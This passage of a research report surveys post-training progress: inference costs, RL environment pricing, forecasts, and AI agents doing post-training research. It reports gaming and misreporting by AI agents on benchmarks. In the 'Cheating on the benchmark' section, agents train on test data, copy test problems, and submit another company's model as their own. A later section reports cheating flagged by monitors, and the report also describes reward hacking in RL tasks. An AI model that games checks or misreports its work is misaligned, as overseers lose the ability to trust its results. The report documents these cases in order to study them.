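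Zhu's rate is sensitive to the dates chosen. February and September 2025 account for half of the fall, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data in those months. Starting one month later lowers the rate to 35% a year. From January to July 2026, he finds no fall. His first version also included August 2026 and gave a rate of 52%, but he had collected that month's prices from a different source. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price did not change.

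The choice of benchmarks matters about as much. When Zhu left out six that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the distances between them on his scale shifted. Because a price index depends on those distances, the estimated price decline shrank to between 29% and 32% a year. Compute-equivalent gains are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks for the same reason.

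Zhu's first version also claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but he has since withdrawn this claim. His three estimates of the yearly change are a rise of 36%, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%, and each is compatible with no change. All three use token counts from the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to earlier months.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
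|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 2023–2026 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 2024–2025 | 5–10× |
| Same, open models, hardware removed | Algorithms, roughly | 2024–2025 | 3× |
| Zhu | List price per token at fixed capability, whole market | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7× |

Zhu's estimate still differs from the others when only the cheapest models are counted. Among his more capable models, the lowest price per token fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the capability threshold. His measure excludes savings from shorter answers, which were the main source of savings in the FrontierMath example. The studies also cover different periods and use different tests, so the difference between them is not a clean estimate of how much shorter answers contributed.

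### Whether inference costs will hold back progress

Ord argues that reasoning models shifted costs from training to use, because they need much longer answers to reach their headline scores. He considers this a serious burden, since leading companies already spend more on running models than on training them.

In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that more inference is often a better use of compute than more RL on tasks that a model can already solve. But it disputes that inference stays expensive, and roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI also doubts Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference. It notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at far smaller scale, and expects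 better training environments to have improved the returns to RL since o3.

The two sides mostly describe different customers. Someone who always wants the best model pays launch prices every time for a growing number of tokens, while someone with a fixed task can wait for a cheaper model. Epoch AI points out that Ord's separate analysis of the cost of long tasks includes only models that were the best available at release, so it cannot show later savings. But Epoch AI's own rate comes from benchmarks, on which distilled models do unusually well. Epoch AI accepts that very small models may never manage long, varied tasks, which would slow the fall.

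Even for the best models, bills are rising partly because tasks are getting larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from doing tasks that need more compute. Another Redwood Research post estimates that the best models complete tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for about 3% of what a human would cost. That share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. If this is right, inference costs are some way from limiting the use of these models, although the estimate does not show whether further gains will need disproportionately more tokens.

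### Fewer tokens for the same score

Token counts, unlike prices, do not include markups. Ord found a threefold saving in tokens from o1 to o3 and another from o3 to GPT-5. Together these give a ninefold saving over the eleven months between the announcements of o1 and GPT-5, or about elevenfold a year. This figure is rough because the two comparisons use different benchmarks.

Much of this saving probably came from more RL compute. Under Ord's rule, ten times the RL compute is equivalent to about three times the tokens, so the increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 would explain the whole saving between them. If RL compute grew only fourfold a year, the rule would give a twofold yearly saving in tokens, and any further saving would have to come from better methods or data.

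Developers can also train directly for shorter answers. Meta used a penalty on thinking time in Muse Spark's RL. In its simplest form, such a reward is:

$$r = \text{correct} - \lambda \times \text{tokens}$$

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If λ is 0.01 per thousand tokens, 5,000 extra tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. Early in training, longer reasoning often raises it by that much. Once the model solves most problems, the easiest way to increase the reward is to use fewer tokens.

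Meta reports that on some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then compressed its reasoning to far fewer tokens, and later lengthened it again to reach higher scores. Meta calls the middle phase thought compression. The final lengthening makes sense if each token had become useful enough that extra ones were again worth the penalty for using them. Meta does not say how many tokens the penalty saved at a fixed score.

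The blog monkfrom.earth quotes Artificial Analysis's counts of the output tokens each model used to complete the Intelligence Index: 58 million for Muse Spark, 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark also scored below the other two models, so part of the difference may reflect a trade-off between token use and score.

Li and Duo (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, used RL to shorten answers by 20% to 40% with similar or better accuracy. A model trained this way only on mathematics also wrote shorter answers to coding and general-knowledge questions. When they applied the method to a software agent model, it used 67% fewer tokens on SWE-bench tasks.

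Methods like these are hard to classify as either training progress or inference progress, since the developer changes the training but the model then uses fewer tokens each time someone runs it. If the shorter answers were equally accurate, a study of training compute per score would show no gain. Yet the developer could use the saved tokens to let the model think longer. At o1's inference slope of 30 points per tenfold increase, a 20% to 40% saving is worth about 3 to 7 points on AIME. At the slope of the o3 chart, the same gain would take about 1.5 to 2.7 times as much RL compute.

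### Comparison with pre-training, and the hardest tasks

The threefold yearly rate from Gundlach and colleagues is close to Epoch AI's 2.8 times for pre-training, but this is weak evidence that inference and pre-training are improving at the same pace. Better pre-training is one reason small models now match older large ones, so the inference rate already includes some of the gains from pre-training.

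The records suggest that, for scores models reached recently, inference has become cheaper at least as fast as pre-training has, and the number of tokens needed may have fallen much faster. For low scores that many models passed long ago, Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 1.7 times a year is slower than the pre-training rate. No published series separates the effect of post-training methods from that of larger RL budgets.

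These savings apply to tasks that some model has already solved, because a study cannot track the price of a score that no model has reached. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a whole benchmark with the best models stayed flat or rose, as better models were larger and reasoned for longer. They cite a report that running the model alone cost $3,000 for OpenAI's breakthrough on ARC-AGI.

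Methods that reduce the tokens needed for reasoning can still help with hard problems if developers use the savings to let models think for longer. At o1's slope, a threefold reduction would allow enough extra reasoning to gain about 14 points on AIME. That slope comes from the middle of the scale, on problems that the model solves some of the time. Epoch AI and Ord agree that more RL can help with tasks that a model cannot do with any amount of inference, and that the newly trained model will then need many tokens to do them.

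## Interviews, insider accounts and forecasts

People who work on training runs know more than their companies publish, but many of them sell the product they describe. Several forecasters made predictions in 2025 that we can now check, though most of the forecasts are too vague to be clearly proven wrong.

### What training environments cost

In January 2026 Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people about training environments. They worked at start-ups that build environments, at the largest AI companies and at smaller model developers. Nine spoke on calls and nine answered in writing.

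An environment is the setting the model acts in, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a travel website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. An imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Imitation of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
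| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with an AI company | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* is the source of the website price and also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these imitations.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, estimates about $2,400 of compute per task. That corresponds to using each task five times, with 64 rollouts each time, where each rollout costs $7.50 (500,000 tokens at $15 per million). A bad task wastes this compute as well as its purchase price.

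Suppose that 40% of one supplier's $200 tasks are usable, compared with 90% of another's $1,000 tasks. If a company spends $2,400 of compute on every task, usable or not, each usable task costs $6,500 from the cheaper supplier and about $3,800 from the more expensive one. With only $240 of compute per task, the cheaper supplier's usable tasks would cost less, at $1,100 against about $1,400. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why companies should pay more for quality as rollouts get longer and need more compute.

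### What makes a task good, and what limits supply

The interviewees' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In a coding task, for example, the model may find the official fix in a later version of the project's files. Builders have to revise graders many times to prevent this. Checking pass rates does not reliably catch it, because a task with a 30% pass rate looks well calibrated even if the model passes only by cheating.

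Task difficulty also matters. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some tasks the model can't solve at first become learnable as training goes on. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. If the model never solves a task, a person should solve it without seeing the answer to make sure it is possible.

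Interviewees generally said experts were easy to find but hard to manage. Companies have to check that contractors are not using language models to write the tasks. One researcher complained that many website imitations are too buggy to be useful. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

Money seems to be a weaker limit. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Training on all of them at Mechanize's rate of $2,400 per task would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 is about $19 billion.

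Founders who sell environments have an interest in saying that good ones are scarce, and none of the interviewees measured how much better tasks improve a model. The closest experimental evidence is from Cheng, Huang and colleagues, whose model improved faster on AIME 2024 when they added a small share of coding problems to its training. Interviewees similarly reported growing demand for office tasks and longer tasks, and less interest in mathematics tasks, which are easy to make but help less with other skills.

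### Millidge's argument about data

If Millidge is right that most algorithmic progress is data progress, this supply of tasks is one of the main limits on post-training. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, from August 2025, he compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. The two have nearly the same design and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger and more targeted data, which included much synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages.

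He also cites spending on human-written training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as he could tell. He thinks this spending may be growing three- to fourfold a year. His argument rests mainly on experience in the field. The comparison of Qwen3 and Llama 2 is not a controlled experiment, because Qwen3 also went through reasoning training.

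Millidge proposed a better test, training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did this for pre-training in 2026 and found a larger gain from data than from model design. Adding the two gains explained 88% of the variation in scores, so they were nearly independent. But the models were small, and Patel and Han think larger models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the data sets were also different selections from the same finite web crawl.

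They did not test RL, and they list the value of new post-training data as an open question. Post-training experiments show that both inputs matter. Recipe changes helped in Khatri and colleagues' RL runs, and better questions helped in Guha and colleagues' fine-tuning.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. He and his co-authors had tried to estimate how much progress came from needing less training text and how much from needing smaller models. They attributed most of it to needing less text, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

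The person who shared Millidge's essay online cited Gundlach and colleagues' paper to support the essay. A reader pointed out that the paper accounts for all but a factor of about three of the measured gain without appealing to data. A co-author of the paper then wrote that they do not claim data explains the rest, and that they measured prediction error, which has no simple relationship to performance on tasks. The person who shared the essay withdrew the point.

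Another reader accepted that data might drive progress but questioned whether this was bad news. AI companies can find valuable skills that their models lack, build tasks that teach those skills, add the tasks to the next training run, and repeat. The reader thought this could automate most jobs within a decade or so without a better learning algorithm, especially if models also improve at things no one trained them to do.

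### Why better tasks may bring less steady returns

Developers can reuse a better algorithm in later training runs at almost no cost. But a model stops learning from a task once it reliably solves it, so developers have to keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones, which require scarcer experts and more checking.

Task budgets, like RL compute, started from a low base. A company that now spends 5% as much on tasks as on research compute would spend equally on both in a little over four years if its task budget quadrupled each year, as Millidge guesses, and its compute budget doubled. Spending on tasks could then grow no faster than the whole budget. Progress that relied on the faster growth would slow unless tasks became cheaper to make, perhaps because AI systems did more of the work.

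Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes another limit, the "human-quality ceiling". So far, developers have improved data by drawing on existing human skill. They filter human writing, pay experts to record their work, and turn existing software into environments. To go beyond the level of the best experts, developers would have to create data better than anything available to copy.

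Forethought expects a one-time slowdown at that point and then continued progress, because people can often write hard problems and check the answers even when they can't solve the problems themselves. It also notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

In a May 2025 post for Epoch AI, Josh You estimated that RL compute would take about a year to catch up with the largest training runs, and he thought progress in reasoning models might slow at that point.

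In August, Ho and Berg predicted in a post for Epoch AI that returns to reasoning training would stay high for at least another year. They saw room for more compute, and thought developers had probably not yet found many of the easy improvements because the method was so new. They expected the largest benefits in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check.

In October's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord allowed for only one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5, but in his November paper he allowed for one or two. He expected later gains to come mostly from longer reasoning.

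Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought that larger RL runs might bring very fast progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reports that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. He used a measure published by the testing organisation METR, the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. This length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically.

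Some people replied that AI companies had spent their new RL compute on poor tasks, and that capabilities would jump once they had good ones. Greenblatt doubted this for several reasons:

- Better environments had probably driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already included them. Steady trends in AI come from many advances that each seem large to the people working on them, and progress would slow if the advances stopped.
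- If companies put more effort into environments, they take it from other work that was probably almost as useful.
- AI systems will help build environments gradually, and he saw no particular reason to expect a sudden threshold in the following year.

He did expect companies to spend heavily on environments. He estimated that the compute for training on a hard software task costs roughly $10 to $1,000, which is below Mechanize's figure but still enough to justify spending a similar amount on the task itself. He also expected better methods for making environments, but thought these would carry over less well than other algorithmic progress to models several years later. He thought a surprise was possible, since he counts about two advances in the past 20 years that clearly broke the trend.

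### How the forecasts held up

Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its capability index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The pace did not slow in the second year. The record rose from 136.6 to 150.0 in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 thirteen months later, so both periods averaged about 15 points a year.

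Josh You's forecast about compute looks right for xAI, judging by the company's Grok 4 chart. The slowdown in capabilities he thought possible did not appear in the index.

Ord's forecast is harder to judge because it concerns only one input, RL compute. From o1 to o3, RL compute grew tenfold and the index score rose 4.4 points. At that rate, the 16-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would have taken about 4,000 times as much RL compute. Even if the gain from o1 to o3 was 7.6 points, the most that the index's margins of error allow, the later gain would have taken more than 100 times as much. RL compute probably did not grow that fast in thirteen months, so better methods, better data, larger base models or longer answers must account for much of the gain. Ord may be right that scaling RL has become expensive, but this has not yet slowed overall progress.

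Ho and Berg's forecast held up, including its prediction about which subjects would benefit most. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress in April 2026 focus on mathematics and programming. But the forecast of "high returns" could fit many outcomes, and the index cannot show how much of the gain was algorithmic.

Greenblatt's prediction of steady progress fits the index best. The evidence is less clear for unreleased models. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz summarised a METR investigation of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that, counting internal models, Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems doing research, so the estimate does not show that better environments caused faster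 progress than the trend. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which makes the conclusion hard to check.

### Why a steady index fits several forecasts

The index reflects the combined effect of compute, data and recipes, which all changed together. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4.4 points, as from o1 to o3, then tenfold growth in a year would account for 4.4 of the 15 points gained, and fourfold growth would account for 2.6. Everything else would have contributed the remaining 10.6 or 12.4 points, and the index would be the same in both cases.

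Safety decisions will make later readings harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week August pause in RL training meant for deployment, and a hold on the company's largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks for its riskier RL environments. In September OpenAI also stopped other training with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. At 15 points a year, two lost weeks would reduce the gain by about 0.6 points, too little to detect. A pause of several months could look like the diminishing returns that Ord and You described.

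### Forecasts from late 2026

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects that within a few years models will be better than people at engineering large computing systems. This would make experiments on new training methods much easier, but he does not expect it to make models fundamentally different.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RL from human feedback, expects progress to slow eventually but sees no evidence that it will within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thinks another ten years of progress are reasonably likely. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* describes several forecasters moving their dates for major AI milestones earlier after METR's report. Their forecasts depend mostly on automated research.

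Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier.

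If he is right, the index may overstate what post-training has achieved, since RL trains models on the same kind of task that benchmarks measure. His data cover only a few months and include little from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures.

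## Cheap experiments and AI agents that do post-training research

Several of the late-2026 forecasts assume that AI systems will speed up AI research. Post-training looks like the easiest place for this to happen. Developers can test a post-training idea on a small model within hours, so a laboratory can test many. A program can score the results, so an AI agent (a language model that writes and runs code over many steps) can test one idea after another without waiting for a person. If this works, post-training methods could improve faster than pre-training methods, which need long runs on large clusters to test.

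The argument fails if results from small models don't hold for large ones, or if agents search badly. It is also weaker if labs are short of chips rather than ideas, because extra researchers would then add little.

### What one experiment costs

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave each post-training method about half an hour on a single chip. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) allowed ten hours. Khatri and colleagues' RL study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, enough for 800,000 of the half-hour trials. The table shows how many experiments of each size a company could run in a day on 100,000 chips, ignoring differences between chips.

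| Experiment | GPU-hours | Runs per day on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One method in Chen and colleagues' study | 0.5 | 4.8 million |
| One PostTrainBench task | 10 | 240,000 |
| One ScaleRL comparison run | 16,000 | 150 |
| Khatri and colleagues' longest run | 100,000 | 24 |

A half-hour experiment is enough to find out whether a set of fine-tuning examples changes how a small model behaves, but not where performance levels off in a long RL run.

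Guha and colleagues have already used many small fine-tuning runs to choose training data, which led to a much better data set.

### Whether small-scale findings hold at large scale

Ho's February post for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas do well in small tests but "don't look good at large scale." If so, a laboratory has to repeat its promising experiments at large scale, and those repeats use most of the compute. Paino's experience is with pre-training, so this is only indirect evidence about post-training.

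Some RL findings depend on scale. In ScaleRL, the longer limit on rollout length overtook the shorter one only after roughly 40,000 GPU-hours, so it would have looked worse in a ten-hour test. Tests on small models can also miss good ideas, perhaps including reasoning training, which Ho doubts would have helped a model as small as GPT-2.

Other findings do carry over to larger models. Khatri and colleagues' precision fix worked on both a small and a larger model. Chen and colleagues took the best method for each of ten behavioural problems, developed on models with 2 to 7 billion weights, and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains held in all ten cases. But a trillion-weight model such as MAI-Thinking-1 is more than 140 times the size of the largest of those small models.

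Findings about which examples to train on may transfer better than findings about rollout length or batch size, whose best values change with the compute budget. No experiment has compared the two kinds directly.

### How well agents post-train a small model

PostTrainBench, published in March 2026, gave each agent a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, a target test, one H100 chip for ten hours and internet access, but no starter code or training data. Four base models and seven tests made 28 tasks. Agents could use any method, as long as they did not train on test questions or submit a different model. A language model checked each run for cheating, and a flagged run received the untrained base model's score.

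The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

| Test | Base model | Base model, with examples in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
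| GPQA | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Python functions | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The base models score 18.1% without any training if the prompt includes a few worked examples. Opus 4.6 beat that by 5.1 points. Function calling, in which a model has to write a request to another program in exactly the right form, accounts for 5.5 points of the difference, so on the other six tests together the agent did slightly worse than the prompt. (The average gives more weight to tests on which official post-training gains least.)

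Much of the agents' improvement therefore seems to come from better answer formatting, which Lyu found also accounts for a large part of some published RL gains. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. Getting near 50% would probably take distillation, RL or new methods.

Agents rarely tried those methods. All of them relied on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort on data and settings. Only Claude agents used RL, and they always used GRPO after a first stage of fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 did this in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Using RL so rarely may be sensible with one chip for ten hours, but it means the benchmark provides little evidence about agents' ability to improve RL.

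In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The base model failed all 20 questions in a first check. The agent wrote a filter to keep test questions out of its training data, then started training on about 203,000 examples. It had underestimated the training time, and the job timed out after nearly six of the agent's ten hours, with 38% of the training done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7%. Two passes through 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's own model use cost $4.62.

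Agents beat the official models in three cases:

- On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version.
- Another agent run brought SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official model.
- On GPQA, an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 33%, compared with 31%.

The GPQA lead is within the noise, since a score near 33% on the 448-question test has a standard error of about 2 points. The function-calling wins are much larger, but the agents had to do well on only one test, while Google and Hugging Face trained general assistants.

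### Cheating on the benchmark

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent with the 89% score, also trained three of the four base models on function-calling test data. The public dataset labels that data "train", and the agent often failed to notice that it contained the test questions. Rank and colleagues would presumably have replaced the 89% if the checker had flagged that run.

Other agents' behavior was harder to excuse. An audit of the later runs found 23 cases of contamination across five agents, 12 of them by Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems and changed only the function names, by adding a suffix. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the whole GPQA test and repeated it ten times. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's official model as its own.

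These cases matter for the forecast as well as for safety, because an automated search finds whatever raises the score, and a laboratory that relies on one has to check far more results than people can read. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations and came second with 21.6%, so an agent does not need to cheat to do well on this benchmark.

### Later scores on the same benchmark

Scores for Anthropic's agents rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 in roughly six months. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) then raised scores without changing the agent's model, by giving the agent written procedures and ready-made scripts for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping. For example, the agent must inspect the test's real format before building any data, and try a small training run before a large one.

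With these procedures, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. Rank and colleagues had measured 20.2% for GPT-5.4 without the procedures, 3 points below Yu and colleagues' 23.2%, so its gain of 3.7 points is hardly larger than the difference between the two measurements. Different chips may explain some of that difference, because Yu and colleagues used an H20 instead of an H100. The 7.5-point gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weaker model, is more convincing.

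Yu and colleagues supplied human engineers' know-how, so the gain does not show that agents can discover better methods, but it does suggest that the earlier scores understated what agents could do with better tools. In one set of runs on Qwen3-4B, the agent trained and evaluated 111 versions and kept seven improvements. That success rate, about one in sixteen, is acceptable when a trial takes an hour but far too low when it takes 16,000 GPU-hours. The agents in both studies used models several versions older than those now on sale, so current agents probably score higher.

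### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues gave agents many more attempts and a score that was harder to game. They chose ten alignment failures, unwanted behaviours such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, described it in writing before seeing any result, trained the model for half an hour and posted the score for the other agents to read.

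The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

They then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. The rules banned benchmark data and the outputs of stronger models. For all ten failures, the agents found methods that beat the untrained model, including on a benchmark they had never seen.

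For comparison, 28 researchers who had each published on one of the failures proposed 30 ideas for seven of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

The comparison heavily favours the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues treat it as evidence that agents can produce promising methods in numbers that people cannot match, rather than as a direct comparison. Model use cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to the results.

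Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", but the test for this was weak. It rejected a method only if a score fell by more than the margin of error, which was about 11 to 13 points for following instructions. The best methods lowered that score for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance, so the fixes probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

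A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agent re-ran the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly stronger than itself, and could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 data sets. Trained on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. But the agent was optimising for that audit, while the full training presumably served many other purposes too.

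Chen and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that agents can do useful post-training research on a well-defined target. In a similar result from March 2026, reported on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Neither study measured progress in reasoning, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes still work during long RL training on other tasks.

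### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without an automatic score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data that differs from what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

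The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews, repairs to crashed machines and hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering.

The agents' judgement was much worse. They started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small or hand-made data sets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their budgets for model use. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the papers.

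Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been biased, since they had answered the question their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. But bias alone is unlikely to explain the low marks, because both papers also broke the conference's page limit.

How much this matters for post-training depends on how much of its progress comes from raising a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know what that share is in frontier development. An agent could find a change like DAPO's higher clipping limit by trial and error. Reasoning training would have been harder to find that way if, as Ho suggests, it looks useless on small models.

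### What the laboratories say about their own automation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up work inside a company. Companies' own figures can show this, but outsiders can rarely check them.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that the claim rests on the company's own metrics. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also measures the work it hands to agents, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the resulting figure, 3.1 workdays, does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

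OpenAI's one public example from post-training is hard to assess. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in post-training a smaller model, which it said saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card does not mention this work.

Anthropic reported in September that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. This share also doesn't measure the speed of research, since the company may hand over the easiest tasks first.

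Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its August assessment, Anthropic found research significantly faster with AI but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. METR later estimated a rough doubling, but its estimate has a wide range, and it attributes most of the speed-up to AI, not all of it. No public estimate yet establishes a sustained doubling caused by AI alone.

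Staff surveys are a poor way to settle the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from them. It also warns that research could speed up substantially well before AI does all of it. Records of actual work avoid the calibration problem. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This measures only code, which is one input to research.

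### The compute bottleneck

A large rise in code output can coexist with a modest rise in research speed because the other parts of the work set the pace. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. The general rule is Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by:

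$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes 40% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.6 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, AI has to speed up more than half of the work, no matter how much faster it makes that part.

Chips may be the harder limit. A company that replaced 1,000 researchers with 100,000 agents would still have the same number of chips. This hardly matters for half-hour trials on one chip, since 100,000 chips could run 48 a day for each agent. But if each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, the same chips could handle only 150 a day for all the agents combined. The agents could still help by choosing better experiments and stopping bad ones early, but that takes the kind of judgement the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

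Post-training therefore has an advantage over pre-training when short fine-tuning runs give reliable results. The advantage shrinks as RL runs approach the size of pre-training runs, because the tests needed to predict the results of larger RL runs also have to grow.

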